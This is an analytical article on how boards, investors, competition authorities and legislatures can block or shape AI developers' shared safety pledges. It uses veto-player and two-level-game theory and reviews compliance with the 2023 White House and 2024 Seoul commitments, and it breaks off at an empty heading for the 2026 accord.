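# How boards, investors, regulators and legislatures affect whether AI developers adopt shared safety commitments

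## What is a shared safety commitment, and who can block one?

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have signed several common safety pledges, in which they promise, for example, to assess their models for severe risks before release. In the autumn of 2026 some of their leaders went further and called for joint limits on the pace of development. A chief executive or another senior officer signs such a pledge, sometimes at a ceremony with a head of government, but directors and controlling shareholders can overrule the signatory. Competition authorities, courts and legislatures can also prohibit what the company has promised, or make the promise harder to keep.

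A frontier developer, often called a lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all qualify. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also uses a relative definition, covering general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company can therefore stop being a frontier developer by falling behind. Some companies that sign pledges are not frontier developers. Sixteen organisations signed at Seoul, including IBM and Samsung Electronics, whose main business is not frontier AI.

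A shared safety commitment is one that two or more developers accept in the same or matching terms. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic made this costly safety decision alone, but it would become a shared commitment if another developer, such as OpenAI, accepted a matching delay. Agreements between rivals face much closer scrutiny under competition law than decisions a company makes by itself.

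Political scientists call a person or body a veto player if an existing policy cannot change without its consent. A veto point is a stage of a decision at which a veto player can stop it. Leverage is the power to make a decision damaging to those making it, without a formal right to block it. An investor who threatens to sell has leverage, and so do engineers who threaten to resign. Such threats sometimes lead management to drop a decision, so formal rights are an imperfect guide to real power. Formal rights can also go unused. The British monarch must assent to every Act of Parliament, but no monarch has withheld assent since 1708.

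### Signing, carrying out and leaving

Adoption means signing a commitment, authorising it internally and putting it into daily practice. A company decides at least twice, once to sign and once to carry out what it signed, and it may later decide to leave. Different people control each decision.

A company needs only one senior officer to sign a shared safety commitment. On 29 September 2026, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on internal controls and audits. Five were chief executives and the sixth was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, although Microsoft had signed at Seoul two years earlier.

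Carrying out a pledge takes money, staff and access to internal systems, so the people who control budgets, computing clusters and release calendars have the most say over whether it is carried out. Nine weeks after the accord's signing ceremony, its signatories were still setting dates. On 3 December they met administration officials and agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027. Anthropic's delay gives some idea of how much labour safety work on this scale takes. UA.News reported that dozens of the company's engineers had already moved from expanding the models' capabilities to compliance, safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were making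 the same move. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) names competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as the obstacles to a coordinated effort, though none of these prevents a chief executive from signing a pledge.

A company exits a commitment when it openly withdraws or makes any revision that removes the commitment's substance. Under a voluntary pledge, it rarely needs anyone else's consent to do either. The Seoul signatories agreed in advance that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they explain the changes publicly, and the other signatories have no vote on those changes. Whoever controls the company's policy, usually management and the board, therefore also controls its exit.

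### Four kinds of instrument

How hard it is to leave depends largely on the legal form of the commitment. There are four main forms, listed here in rising order of legal force:

- **Voluntary pledge:** the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies signed at Seoul in May 2024.
- **Code of practice backed by a statute:** the European Union's 2025 code for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show compliance with the EU AI Act.
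- **National or state law:** California's 2025 frontier AI statute, which obliges large developers to publish a safety framework.
- **Treaty:** the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and it usually affects a company only after those states pass their own laws or rules. A state law with penalties may matter more to a lab than a treaty without them.

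Most of the shared restraints on frontier developers are currently voluntary pledges, the weakest of these forms. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, from the rules on sentencing software in American courts to inspection under a treaty. He describes the labs' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that operates in practice for the most capable systems, and also as the weakest institutional design of the six. Rost stresses that the ratings are his own judgement, but his test of accountability is useful. It requires that outsiders can observe the company's conduct, that a competent body can make the company justify it, and that this body can impose consequences. A pledge to accept audits partly meets the first requirement, but it does little for the third unless somebody outside the company can act on what the auditor finds.

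### One pledge, from signature to statute

If the chief executives of several labs pledged to have outside auditors examine each new frontier model before its release, they would go further than the Seoul commitments. The Seoul signatories agreed to consider external evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risk. The White House accord comes closer to such a pledge, since its signatories agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, it names no common auditor or single testing method, which leaves each company considerable choice over who examines it and how.

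The chief executive is the first person who can keep a company out of a shared safety commitment. A refusal doesn't stop other companies from going ahead unless they have made their own promises conditional on every company signing.

The board can forbid the pledge outright. In an ordinary company, the directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and they have the final say on company policy. They may have legitimate reasons to hesitate. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists trade secrets, liability and fiduciary duties (the directors' legal duties to the company and its shareholders) among the risks companies face when they coordinate on safety. An auditor who can inspect training records might see trade secrets. A board can also delay the pledge without voting against it, for instance by asking for another legal review or not budgeting for the auditor.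 Delay would be even easier under the White House accord, because a board committee is supposed to receive the auditors' reports and make sure problems are fixed, and that part of the accord has no effect if the committee does not meet.

Investors differ in their power to block a commitment. A controlling shareholder can replace the directors and so has a formal, if indirect, veto. Other investors may have a contractual right to approve certain decisions, but these rights usually cover mergers, new shares and sales of the business, and would seldom cover an audit pledge. Most investors can only put pressure on the company by selling their shares, voting against directors, or staying out of the next funding round. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history by UA.News' figures. Amodei announced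 the six-week delay eleven days later. Shareholders of a listed company do not ordinarily vote on training schedules, but those who disliked the delay could sell. Audits would probably cost far less than six weeks of lost training time, so investors would likely object to them less.

The wording of a pledge affects whether a competition authority has grounds to object. American companies don't need official permission to hire an auditor, and Holland & Knight note that outside evaluators can work inside a lab without any coordination between competitors. The authority has little to object to if each signatory picks its own auditor and sets its own release dates. But a pledge that no lab will release a model until all of them have passed an audit starts to resemble an agreement to restrict output, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, may prohibit. The Department of Justice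 or the Federal Trade Commission could then investigate and try to stop it.

A common standard can also cause legal trouble if companies agree not to exceed it. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Labs that agreed to test no more than a shared minimum would be in a similar position.

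More often, the authority delays a commitment. Companies can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement, and cautious lawyers may advise them to wait for the answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected competition experts' views on safety cooperation. Most opposed a special exemption and saw value in official guidance, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies to such requests. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that guidance governs only how the agencies use their own discretion, so private parties may still sue even after a favourable letter. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new private lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow the technology down. Such a suit raises the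 cost of a pledge from the day it begins, and can end in a court order against the pledge.

A purely voluntary pledge does not need the legislature's consent. The legislature could in principle outlaw the arrangement by statute, but its more practical power is to withhold a law that the signatories want. They may want the audits to bind rivals who never signed, which requires codification, or turning the voluntary commitment into a legal duty. In the United States, a federal statute must pass both chambers of Congress and then either be signed by the president or be passed again over his veto. Amodei asked for such a statute in his essay of 30 November, and his proposals included mandatory independent audits. He argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Axios (2026) observed in *AI leaders beg* that there were no new laws eleven weeks after his first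 appeal. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan regulatory capture, because large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups cannot. The objection has some force for audits, since a thorough examination may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Applying the law only to the most capable models would address much of this objection.

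Congress can also block state action and withhold antitrust exemptions. The White House (2026) has proposed a national policy framework that would override state AI laws. Congress has not enacted it, but if it did, supporters of compulsory audits might no longer be able to turn to a sympathetic state. Congress alone can also grant a statutory exemption from antitrust law. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Labs that make their pledge depend on such an exemption give Congress a veto over it, even though they could have made at least a simpler version without one.

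| Veto point | Inside or outside the company | Formal veto or leverage | Effect on the audit pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Inside | Formal veto over the company's own signature | Can forbid |
| Board of directors | Inside | Formal veto | Can forbid or delay |
| Controlling shareholder | Inside | Formal veto, through the power to replace directors | Can forbid |
| Other investors | Outside | Leverage, unless a contract requires their consent | Can raise the cost |
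| Competition authority | Outside | Leverage over separate audits; formal power to act against joint limits on release | Can delay or raise the cost; can forbid joint limits, in the US subject to the courts |
| Private plaintiffs | Outside | Leverage, unless a court rules for them | Can raise the cost |
| Legislature | Outside | Formal veto over codification and over any antitrust exemption | Can keep the audits voluntary; could forbid them by statute |

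## When does another veto prevent agreement?

An additional veto player makes agreement harder only if it would refuse something that all the existing veto players would accept. A director who wants roughly what the chief executive and the other directors want can hold a veto without changing the outcome. The number of veto players is therefore a poor guide to whether a shared safety commitment will be adopted. Their preferences, and how far those are from the existing policy, matter more.

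In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory of political institutions on this idea. He expected the United States and Italy to have trouble changing their laws because both have several veto players, even though the United States is a presidential system with two parties and Italy is a parliamentary system with many. He thought faster change was possible in Britain and Greece, where he counted only one veto player.

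Each veto player prefers some set of alternatives to the existing policy. The win-set is the overlap of these sets, because every veto player must consent to a change. Adding a veto player can shrink the win-set or leave it the same, but can never enlarge it. When the win-set is small, large departures from the existing policy are impossible, which Tsebelis calls policy stability. Having many veto players with distant preferences is enough to produce policy stability, but a policy can also be stable without them. For example, a founder who controls a lab alone could rewrite its safety policy overnight, but might like the policy and leave it unchanged for years.

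### Three labs and one standard

Suppose three labs are negotiating a common standard for testing their models. Strictness runs from 0 to 100, and the existing standard is 20. Each veto player has an ideal point, the strictness they would choose alone, and dislikes a standard more the further it is from that point in either direction.

A player with an ideal point x above the existing standard of 20 accepts any standard from 20 to 2x − 20, which is as far above x as 20 is below it. A player at 35 accepts anything from 20 to 50. The example assumes that players consent when they like the new standard and the existing one equally, and that Lab A's investors have a contractual right to block the deal, which few investors have in practice.

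| Veto player | Ideal point | Standards accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's chief executive | 70 | 20 to 100 |
| Lab A's board | 60 | 20 to 100 |
| Lab A's investors | 35 | 20 to 50 |
| Lab B's controlling founder | 40 | 20 to 60 |
| Lab C's controlling founder | 25 | 20 to 30 |

Lab A needs the consent of all three of its veto players, so it accepts only standards from 20 to 50. The board's veto doesn't change this range, since the investors would reject a standard of 51 anyway. Lab B's founder doesn't change it either, so Labs A and B can agree on a standard as high as 50. Lab C's founder, however, limits an agreement among all three labs to at most 30.

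Tsebelis calls this principle the absorption rule: adding a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the others does not change which proposals can pass. Lab B's founder, at 40, is between Lab A's investors at 35 and its chief executive at 70, and will accept any change that both of them accept. Tsebelis (2000) gives a short proof in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*. Take the point halfway between the existing policy and the proposal. Everyone on the proposal's side of that point prefers the proposal, and if the original veto players are all on that side, so is anyone between them. For a move from 20 to 50, the halfway point is 35. Lab A's investors are exactly on it and consent by the tie rule, Lab B's founder is above it and accepts, and Lab C's founder is below it and refuses. The proof also works for agreements with several terms, such as testing and publication, if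 the new player's ideal point lies within the area enclosed by the other players' ideal points.

When French President Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority in parliament, he refused to sign ordinances that the government wanted to issue. The government then introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto. A president from the same side as the majority can also refuse to sign ordinances, but Tsebelis treats that veto as absorbed because such a president wants much the same things as parliament.

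The win-set gives a range of possible agreements, and whoever makes the proposal often chooses among them. If Lab A's chief executive can make Lab B a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the offer will be 50, the closest available point to 70. Lab A's investors would propose 35 instead. Once Lab C joins, the proposer can shift the agreement by five points at most, because everyone prefers 25 to any lower number and Lab C's founder refuses anything above 30. Tsebelis finds the same pattern in legislatures, where control of the agenda matters less as the win-set gets smaller.

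### Vetoes after adoption

In this example, the three labs adopt a standard of 30, but Lab C's founder always preferred 25 and now wants to return to it. If exit is free, nobody can stop the founder. If the agreement requires Labs A and B to consent to the change, they will refuse, because everyone with a veto in those labs has an ideal point above 30. Vetoes kept the standard low during the negotiation, but under this consent rule they also prevent Lab C from lowering it later.

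They also keep it from rising, since Lab C's founder will reject anything above 30. The standard is stuck, as any policy is when some veto players want more of it and others want less. Tsebelis applies this reasoning to government budgets, and expects countries with many veto players to keep running large deficits if they already have high debts, as Italy did, and small ones if they have low debts, as Switzerland did. He takes no position on whether stability is desirable, because that depends on one's view of the existing policy.

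Supporters of safety commitments would like few actors to be able to block adoption and many to be able to block withdrawal. Voluntary pledges tend to work the other way, because a lab may need several internal approvals to join one but rarely needs a rival's consent to leave.

Letting a majority of members revise an agreement could keep it from getting stuck. The European Union did something similar in 1987, when the Single European Act took effect and moved many decisions from unanimity to a qualified majority. Tsebelis credits this change with the passage of hundreds of laws and the completion of the single market within five years. In the example, requiring only two of the three votes would let Lab A and Lab B raise the standard from 30 to 40. But Lab C's founder would foresee this. A standard of 40 is fifteen points from the founder's ideal, while the original 20 is only five points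 away, so Lab C might never join an agreement with majority voting.

### Bargaining with rivals and with one's own side

Unlike the negotiators in this example, real negotiators have to find out what everyone will accept, and they bargain with their own organisation while they bargain with the other side. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) calls this a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators reach a tentative deal with each other. At the second, each seeks approval for it at home. Any change made at home would reopen the negotiation, so the people there can only accept or reject the deal.

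Putnam was mainly interested in governments, but he described his negotiators as representatives of two "organizations" and gave labour and management as an example. Chief executives who must satisfy their boards fit this description well. Lawyers use "ratification" for a country's formal consent to a treaty, but Putnam used it for any approval, formal or informal, that an agreement needs before it can work. By his definition, a trade union that refuses to cooperate with an austerity programme has failed to ratify it.

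A negotiator can benefit when few possible agreements would win approval at home. During the talks over the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to accept the new treaty. Because the Senate could reject it, the warning gave Panama a reason to ask for less.

The same thing can happen between labs, where a constraint that improves a negotiator's terms can prevent a deal if it is slightly tighter. Suppose Lab C also has a chief executive with an ideal point of 30, who would accept anything up to 40. Without the founder's veto, Lab A and Lab B could push the executive to 40. With the founder at 25, the executive can truthfully say that 30 is the limit, and so gets his or her preferred standard. But if the founder's ideal point were 20, the founder would accept no change. The talks would fail, leaving the standard ten points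 below the executive's ideal point.

Negotiators may also exaggerate their constraints, and the other side often cannot check. Putnam found that participants in the 1978 Bonn economic summit were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics. Such mistakes lead to what he calls involuntary defection, in which a leader sincerely makes a promise but fails to get it approved. After the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for example, Congress declined to abolish a method of valuing imports that American negotiators had agreed to give up. The threat of punishment may deter a chief executive who plans to break a pledge, but it does little when the board never approved the pledge. A rival developer would do better to ask for evidence of the board's consent before relying on the chief executive's signature.

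### How a conditional commitment creates agreement

We can now change one assumption about Lab A's investors. They want to stay at 20 while rivals are unconstrained, because they fear that a stricter standard would slow Lab A down and lose it customers. If the rivals accept the same standard, the investors' ideal point moves to 35.

Lab A can no longer make a pledge alone. Its investors have an ideal point of 20, so they accept only 2 × 20 − 20 = 20. They will block even a standard of 21, although the chief executive wants 70 and the board wants 60. But Lab A can offer to adopt 50 on the condition that Lab B does too, with the promise lapsing if Lab B leaves. The investors' ideal point is then 35, so they accept standards up to 2 × 35 − 20 = 50. Lab B's founder would accept up to 60, so the two labs can agree on 50.

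The investors may be no more concerned about safety than before. They may always have preferred a strict standard for everyone to a loose one for everyone, but Lab A could not offer them that choice without Lab B. Putnam calls a similar mechanism synergistic linkage. An international deal creates an option that nobody at home could have provided, and some opponents of a policy then accept it even though their preferences haven't changed.

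Putnam's main case is the Bonn summit. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus of 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the measure that foreigners were demanding but could not get it through alone. The governments carried out nearly everything they had promised, though the plan Carter adopted in April 1979 would not fully free oil prices until October 1981. Putnam acknowledges that it is hard to prove the governments would have acted differently without the summit.

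The Bonn agreement contained no formal conditions. Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices. He still kept his promise, partly because breaking it would have been very damaging politically. Leaders who expect to deal with each other again can sometimes do without an explicit condition. Lab A's investors might still want one, since they could lose money while waiting to see whether Lab B kept its word.

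The standard that can be agreed depends heavily on which rivals the condition names. If the investors are satisfied once Lab B joins, the standard can be 50. If they also insist on Lab C, they give its founder a veto and the limit falls to 30. A promise that takes effect only when every lab has joined would give the most reluctant lab a veto over all the others. Lab A should therefore name as few rivals as its investors will tolerate, though it cannot leave out a competitor strong enough to take its customers.

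### Evidence from trade agreements

Labs have made too few agreements to test these ideas statistically, but countries have signed hundreds of trade agreements. *Vetoing Co-operation* (Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse, 2007) uses those agreements to test whether veto players make international agreements less likely. Its spatial model has the same acceptance rule as the example above.

The study covered 194 countries from 1950 to 1999. Each of its 339,910 observations was a pair of countries in a given year, and the outcome was whether the pair entered a reciprocal trade agreement the following year. About 0.7 per cent did. The measure of veto players was an index by Witold Henisz that runs from 0 to 1. It rises with the number of branches of government that can block the executive, and rises further when different parties control them. The average score was about 0.18 and the highest about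 0.7. The study used logistic regression, a method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and controlled for democracy, trade, the size of each economy, alliances, disputes and distance.

The predicted chance of an agreement fell by more than 50 per cent when one country's score rose from the average to the maximum, and by more than 75 per cent when both countries' scores did. Because such agreements are rare in any one year, the larger drop means about fourteen fewer pairs of countries reaching an agreement each year.

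These figures probably overstate the effect, because countries with many veto players differ from other countries in ways the controls may miss. When Mansfield and colleagues added country fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between countries, the coefficients on veto players shrank from about −1.6 and −1.7 to about −0.7 each, though they remained statistically significant. The smaller coefficient is the more cautious estimate to rely on. It still implies a considerable effect, with a rise in veto players from the average to the maximum in one country cutting the odds of an agreement by a little over a quarter.

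The association also varied with what an agreement demanded, and was stronger for customs unions and other deep forms of integration. It was less than half as strong when the researchers included arrangements in which European countries opened their markets to poorer ones without asking for similar access in return. The theory predicts this because a veto player has little reason to block an agreement that doesn't change their own country's policy. By the same logic, a pledge that describes what labs already do should pass easily even where many actors could veto it.

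*Votes, Vetoes, and Preferential Trading Agreements* (Mansfield and Milner, 2010) examined the ratification of trade agreements between 1950 and 2005, because signing is only the first step. It recorded each country's decision separately, since partners often ratify in different years. Countries with more veto players were again less likely to join, while democracies were more likely to join than autocracies. Democracies also tend to have more veto players, so a political system can have many people able to block an agreement and also leaders with strong reasons to want one.

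Mansfield and Milner argue that negotiators cannot always get around vetoes by weakening an agreement, because the foreign partner must also accept it and often wants exactly the concessions that domestic veto players most oppose. Some weakening or reshaping does seem to occur, however. Elsig and Allee (2017), in *Veto Players and the Contents of Preferential Trade Agreements*, examined more than a dozen features of trade agreements and found that veto players systematically influence what the agreements include and omit. Counting signed agreements misses this influence. Counting safety pledges has the same limitation, since a phrase such as "as appropriate" may have been included to win somebody's consent.

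None of this research tests whether vetoes make an agreement last. Mansfield and colleagues recorded only the year countries entered an agreement, so the prediction that veto players protect a commitment after adoption needs other evidence.

### Where companies differ from legislatures

Tsebelis designed his theory for lawmaking. A law applies even to the people who voted against it, and if a bill fails, the old law remains in force for everyone. Labs, however, each set their own policy. If Lab C refuses to join, Lab A and Lab B can still adopt 50, unless they have made their own promises conditional on Lab C joining.

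The existing policy is also less secure than an old law, because competition could push testing standards down while the labs negotiate. If Lab C's founder expects the common standard to fall to 10 without a deal, the founder will compare any proposal with 10 and accept a standard of up to 2 × 25 − 10, or 40. The three labs could then agree on 40 instead of 30, even though nobody's ideal point had changed. Putnam makes the general point that people accept fewer agreements when they have little to lose from failing to agree. A lab that expects to win an unrestrained race therefore has less reason to compromise than one that expects to lose it.

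Ideal points are hard to observe. Legislators vote in public and parties publish programmes, but boards usually deliberate in private, and executives have reasons to misstate what their directors would accept. Ganghof (2003), in a critical review of this literature, notes that explanations based on veto players are plausible from the outset, since people can be expected to use a veto in their own interests. This makes it easy to explain any failure to agree afterwards by assuming that somebody objected. To avoid this circular reasoning, a researcher needs evidence of a director's or investor's views from before the decision, such as earlier votes, letters or contract terms.

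Finally, the theory does not easily account for leverage. Tsebelis sets aside payments and favours between players, because almost any outcome becomes possible once one player can buy another's consent. Mansfield and colleagues consider such payments and conclude that extra veto players still never make agreement easier, since whoever pays can spend no more than the deal is worth to them. An investor who threatens to sell shares uses a penalty instead of a payment to influence a decision that he or she cannot forbid. If Lab A's investors had only this power, 50 would no longer be a firm limit. Lab A and Lab B could go as far as 60, where Lab B's founder would stop them, if Lab A's directors were willing to accept the fall in the share price.

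## What have several labs signed together, and did they keep it?

AI developers have made three prominent voluntary pledges together: the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 2026. A government convened the companies each time, and none of the pledges carries a penalty. Even a pledge that is easy to agree to can be hard to keep, because a general promise to test models or guard them against theft may require money, staff and access that nobody approved at the signing. Researchers have examined the 2023 commitments most closely, and the first deadlines under the 2026 accord fall at the end of December.

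### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, President Biden convened the first seven companies to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). That September, his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, brought in eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple signed in July 2024. The most notable absentee was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which launched in the same month as the first signing.

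The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the three-page text that the September group accepted, contains no penalty and does not require a company's board to approve the pledge. There is no public record of whether any board voted on it. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

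Some of the duties apply only to certain models, and the July and September signatories accepted different limits. For the July signatories, these duties covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company some way behind the frontier could therefore have released a new model without taking on any of them. The September signatories accepted the duties for any model more powerful than their own best existing one, so the duties also applied to companies that were never close to the frontier.

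Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories on the eight commitments.

| Commitment | What the companies undertook | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attack their own major new models to find dangerous behaviour, using internal testers and outside experts | 35% |
| Information sharing | Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments, and set up or join a forum for safety standards | 53% |
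| Model weight security | Restrict access to unreleased weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run a programme to detect insider threats | 17% or 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report flaws, or add AI to an existing bug bounty scheme | 34% |
| Provenance | Watermark or otherwise label AI-generated audio and images, and build tools to identify them | 92% |
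| Public reporting | Publish a report on each significant new model, with its safety tests, limitations and societal risks | 64% |
| Societal risk research | Empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, and protect children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help workers, students and citizens adapt to AI | 35% |

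To produce these figures, Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, which required 480 decisions. Two of the researchers made each decision separately, citing a source and a quotation, and agreed on 363 (75.6 per cent). The whole team discussed the rest. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, so a zero means that they found insufficient public evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise.

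The average company satisfied 53.3 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30.

| Signed | Scores by company | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, Amazon 66.7%, Meta 66.7%, Inflection 36.7% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53.3%, Nvidia 50.0%, Salesforce 50.0%, Cohere 43.3%, Palantir 36.7% or 46.7%, Scale AI 36.7% or 40.0%, Adobe 36.7%, Stability AI 36.7% | 44.6% |
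| July 2024 | Apple 13.3% | 13.3% |

Wang and colleagues give two totals each for Palantir and Scale AI. Their two averages for weight security differ because Palantir scores zero in one count and full marks in the other. Weight security has the lowest average of the eight commitments in both counts.

The July 2023 signatories scored much higher than the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to the July group's existing business practices, since both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence and the July group had only slightly longer. The gap was even larger between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety. The forum's six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies.

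All six forum members had also signed in July, so it is hard to tell whether signing early or belonging to the forum explains their higher scores. Inflection was the only company to sign in July without joining the forum, and it scored below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but its score gives little support to the idea that signing early made the difference. Forum membership may not have made the difference either. The forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, but its members are also some of the largest and best-funded developers, with more staff to write the documents that earn points.

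The averages also hide big differences between parts of the same commitment. All sixteen companies got credit for belonging to a forum on safety standards because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government body then responsible for testing models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models. On public reporting, all sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations.

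The 92 per cent for provenance is too generous. Half the companies did not make audio or image models, and they got full marks for a duty that hardly applied to them. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment. The scores for weight security, by contrast, may be too low. Wang and colleagues point out that the duty made little sense for companies that largely do not develop models, so some of the zeros may not reflect how carefully a company protects its technology.

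### What public disclosure leaves out

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged the companies to publish anything. A lab with an excellent insider-threat programme might keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves, and would then score zero for it. Some low scores are therefore probably too low. However, every security indicator was met by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible without helping thieves much.

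Other scores may be too high, because Wang and colleagues relied on what companies wrote about themselves without inspecting any of the work. They also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse material.

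Wang and colleagues did not accept every claim the companies made. Meta argued that it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but it got no point because the scoring counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty programme, but got no point because it had not made clear that the programme covered its AI systems.

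The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed anything. A lab that had tested its models with outside experts for years before July 2023 would get the same credit as one that started because of the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they have done and explaining what they would not have done otherwise. Companies may be tempted to exaggerate the second part, but even an imperfect account would be more useful than the current lack of one.

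The journalist Melissa Heikkilä had earlier found broadly similar results. A year after the first signing, she asked the seven companies that signed in July what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less progress on information sharing and third-party reporting. Her evidence has much the same weakness as theirs because it also came from the companies.

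Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, said the Biden administration knew voluntary pledges would not be enough, so Biden followed them with an executive order (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). Once that order was gone, only the companies' promises were left.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced sixteen signatories in May 2024. Nine had already made the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu.ai, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Apple, Nvidia and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were not on the original list.

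The Seoul signatories affirmed practices that closely match the eight White House commitments, so the seven newcomers accepted most of that earlier pledge. The signatories' main new duty was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Under the text set out by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, each company's framework would define the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and describe how it would keep its models below them. Each company would also assess its models before deployment and, "as appropriate", during training.

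The companies promised more than they had in 2023. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. But each lab chooses its own thresholds, though it should take advice from its home government and others where appropriate. It also measures the risk and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. A lab could comply by setting a very high threshold, and outsiders would struggle to prove a breach.

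The commitments also require companies to assign responsibility and sufficient resources to the work, but not to obtain their boards' approval. Companies must be open about how they carry out the pledge, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They should share the details they withhold from the public with trusted bodies, such as their home governments. No one can penalise a company that breaks these commitments.

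It is easier to check whether the companies published their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, within about a week of the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft that month. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. Ten were original Seoul signatories, and the other two, Nvidia and Magic, joined the commitments later.

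The six original signatories missing from METR's count were IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Some may have published documents that METR did not consider frontier safety policies, and several were not training models near the frontier. Still, all sixteen had promised a framework, and about nine months was a reasonable time to write one.

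The timing suggests that the deadline made some difference. The Seoul commitments required little new from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on publishing frameworks, but three other large companies published theirs within days of each other, just as the deadline arrived. They might have written frameworks anyway, though probably not all in the same fortnight. This is evidence only about publication, since a company can publish a clear framework on time and still not follow it when a profitable model is ready for release.

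### The White House accord of 2026

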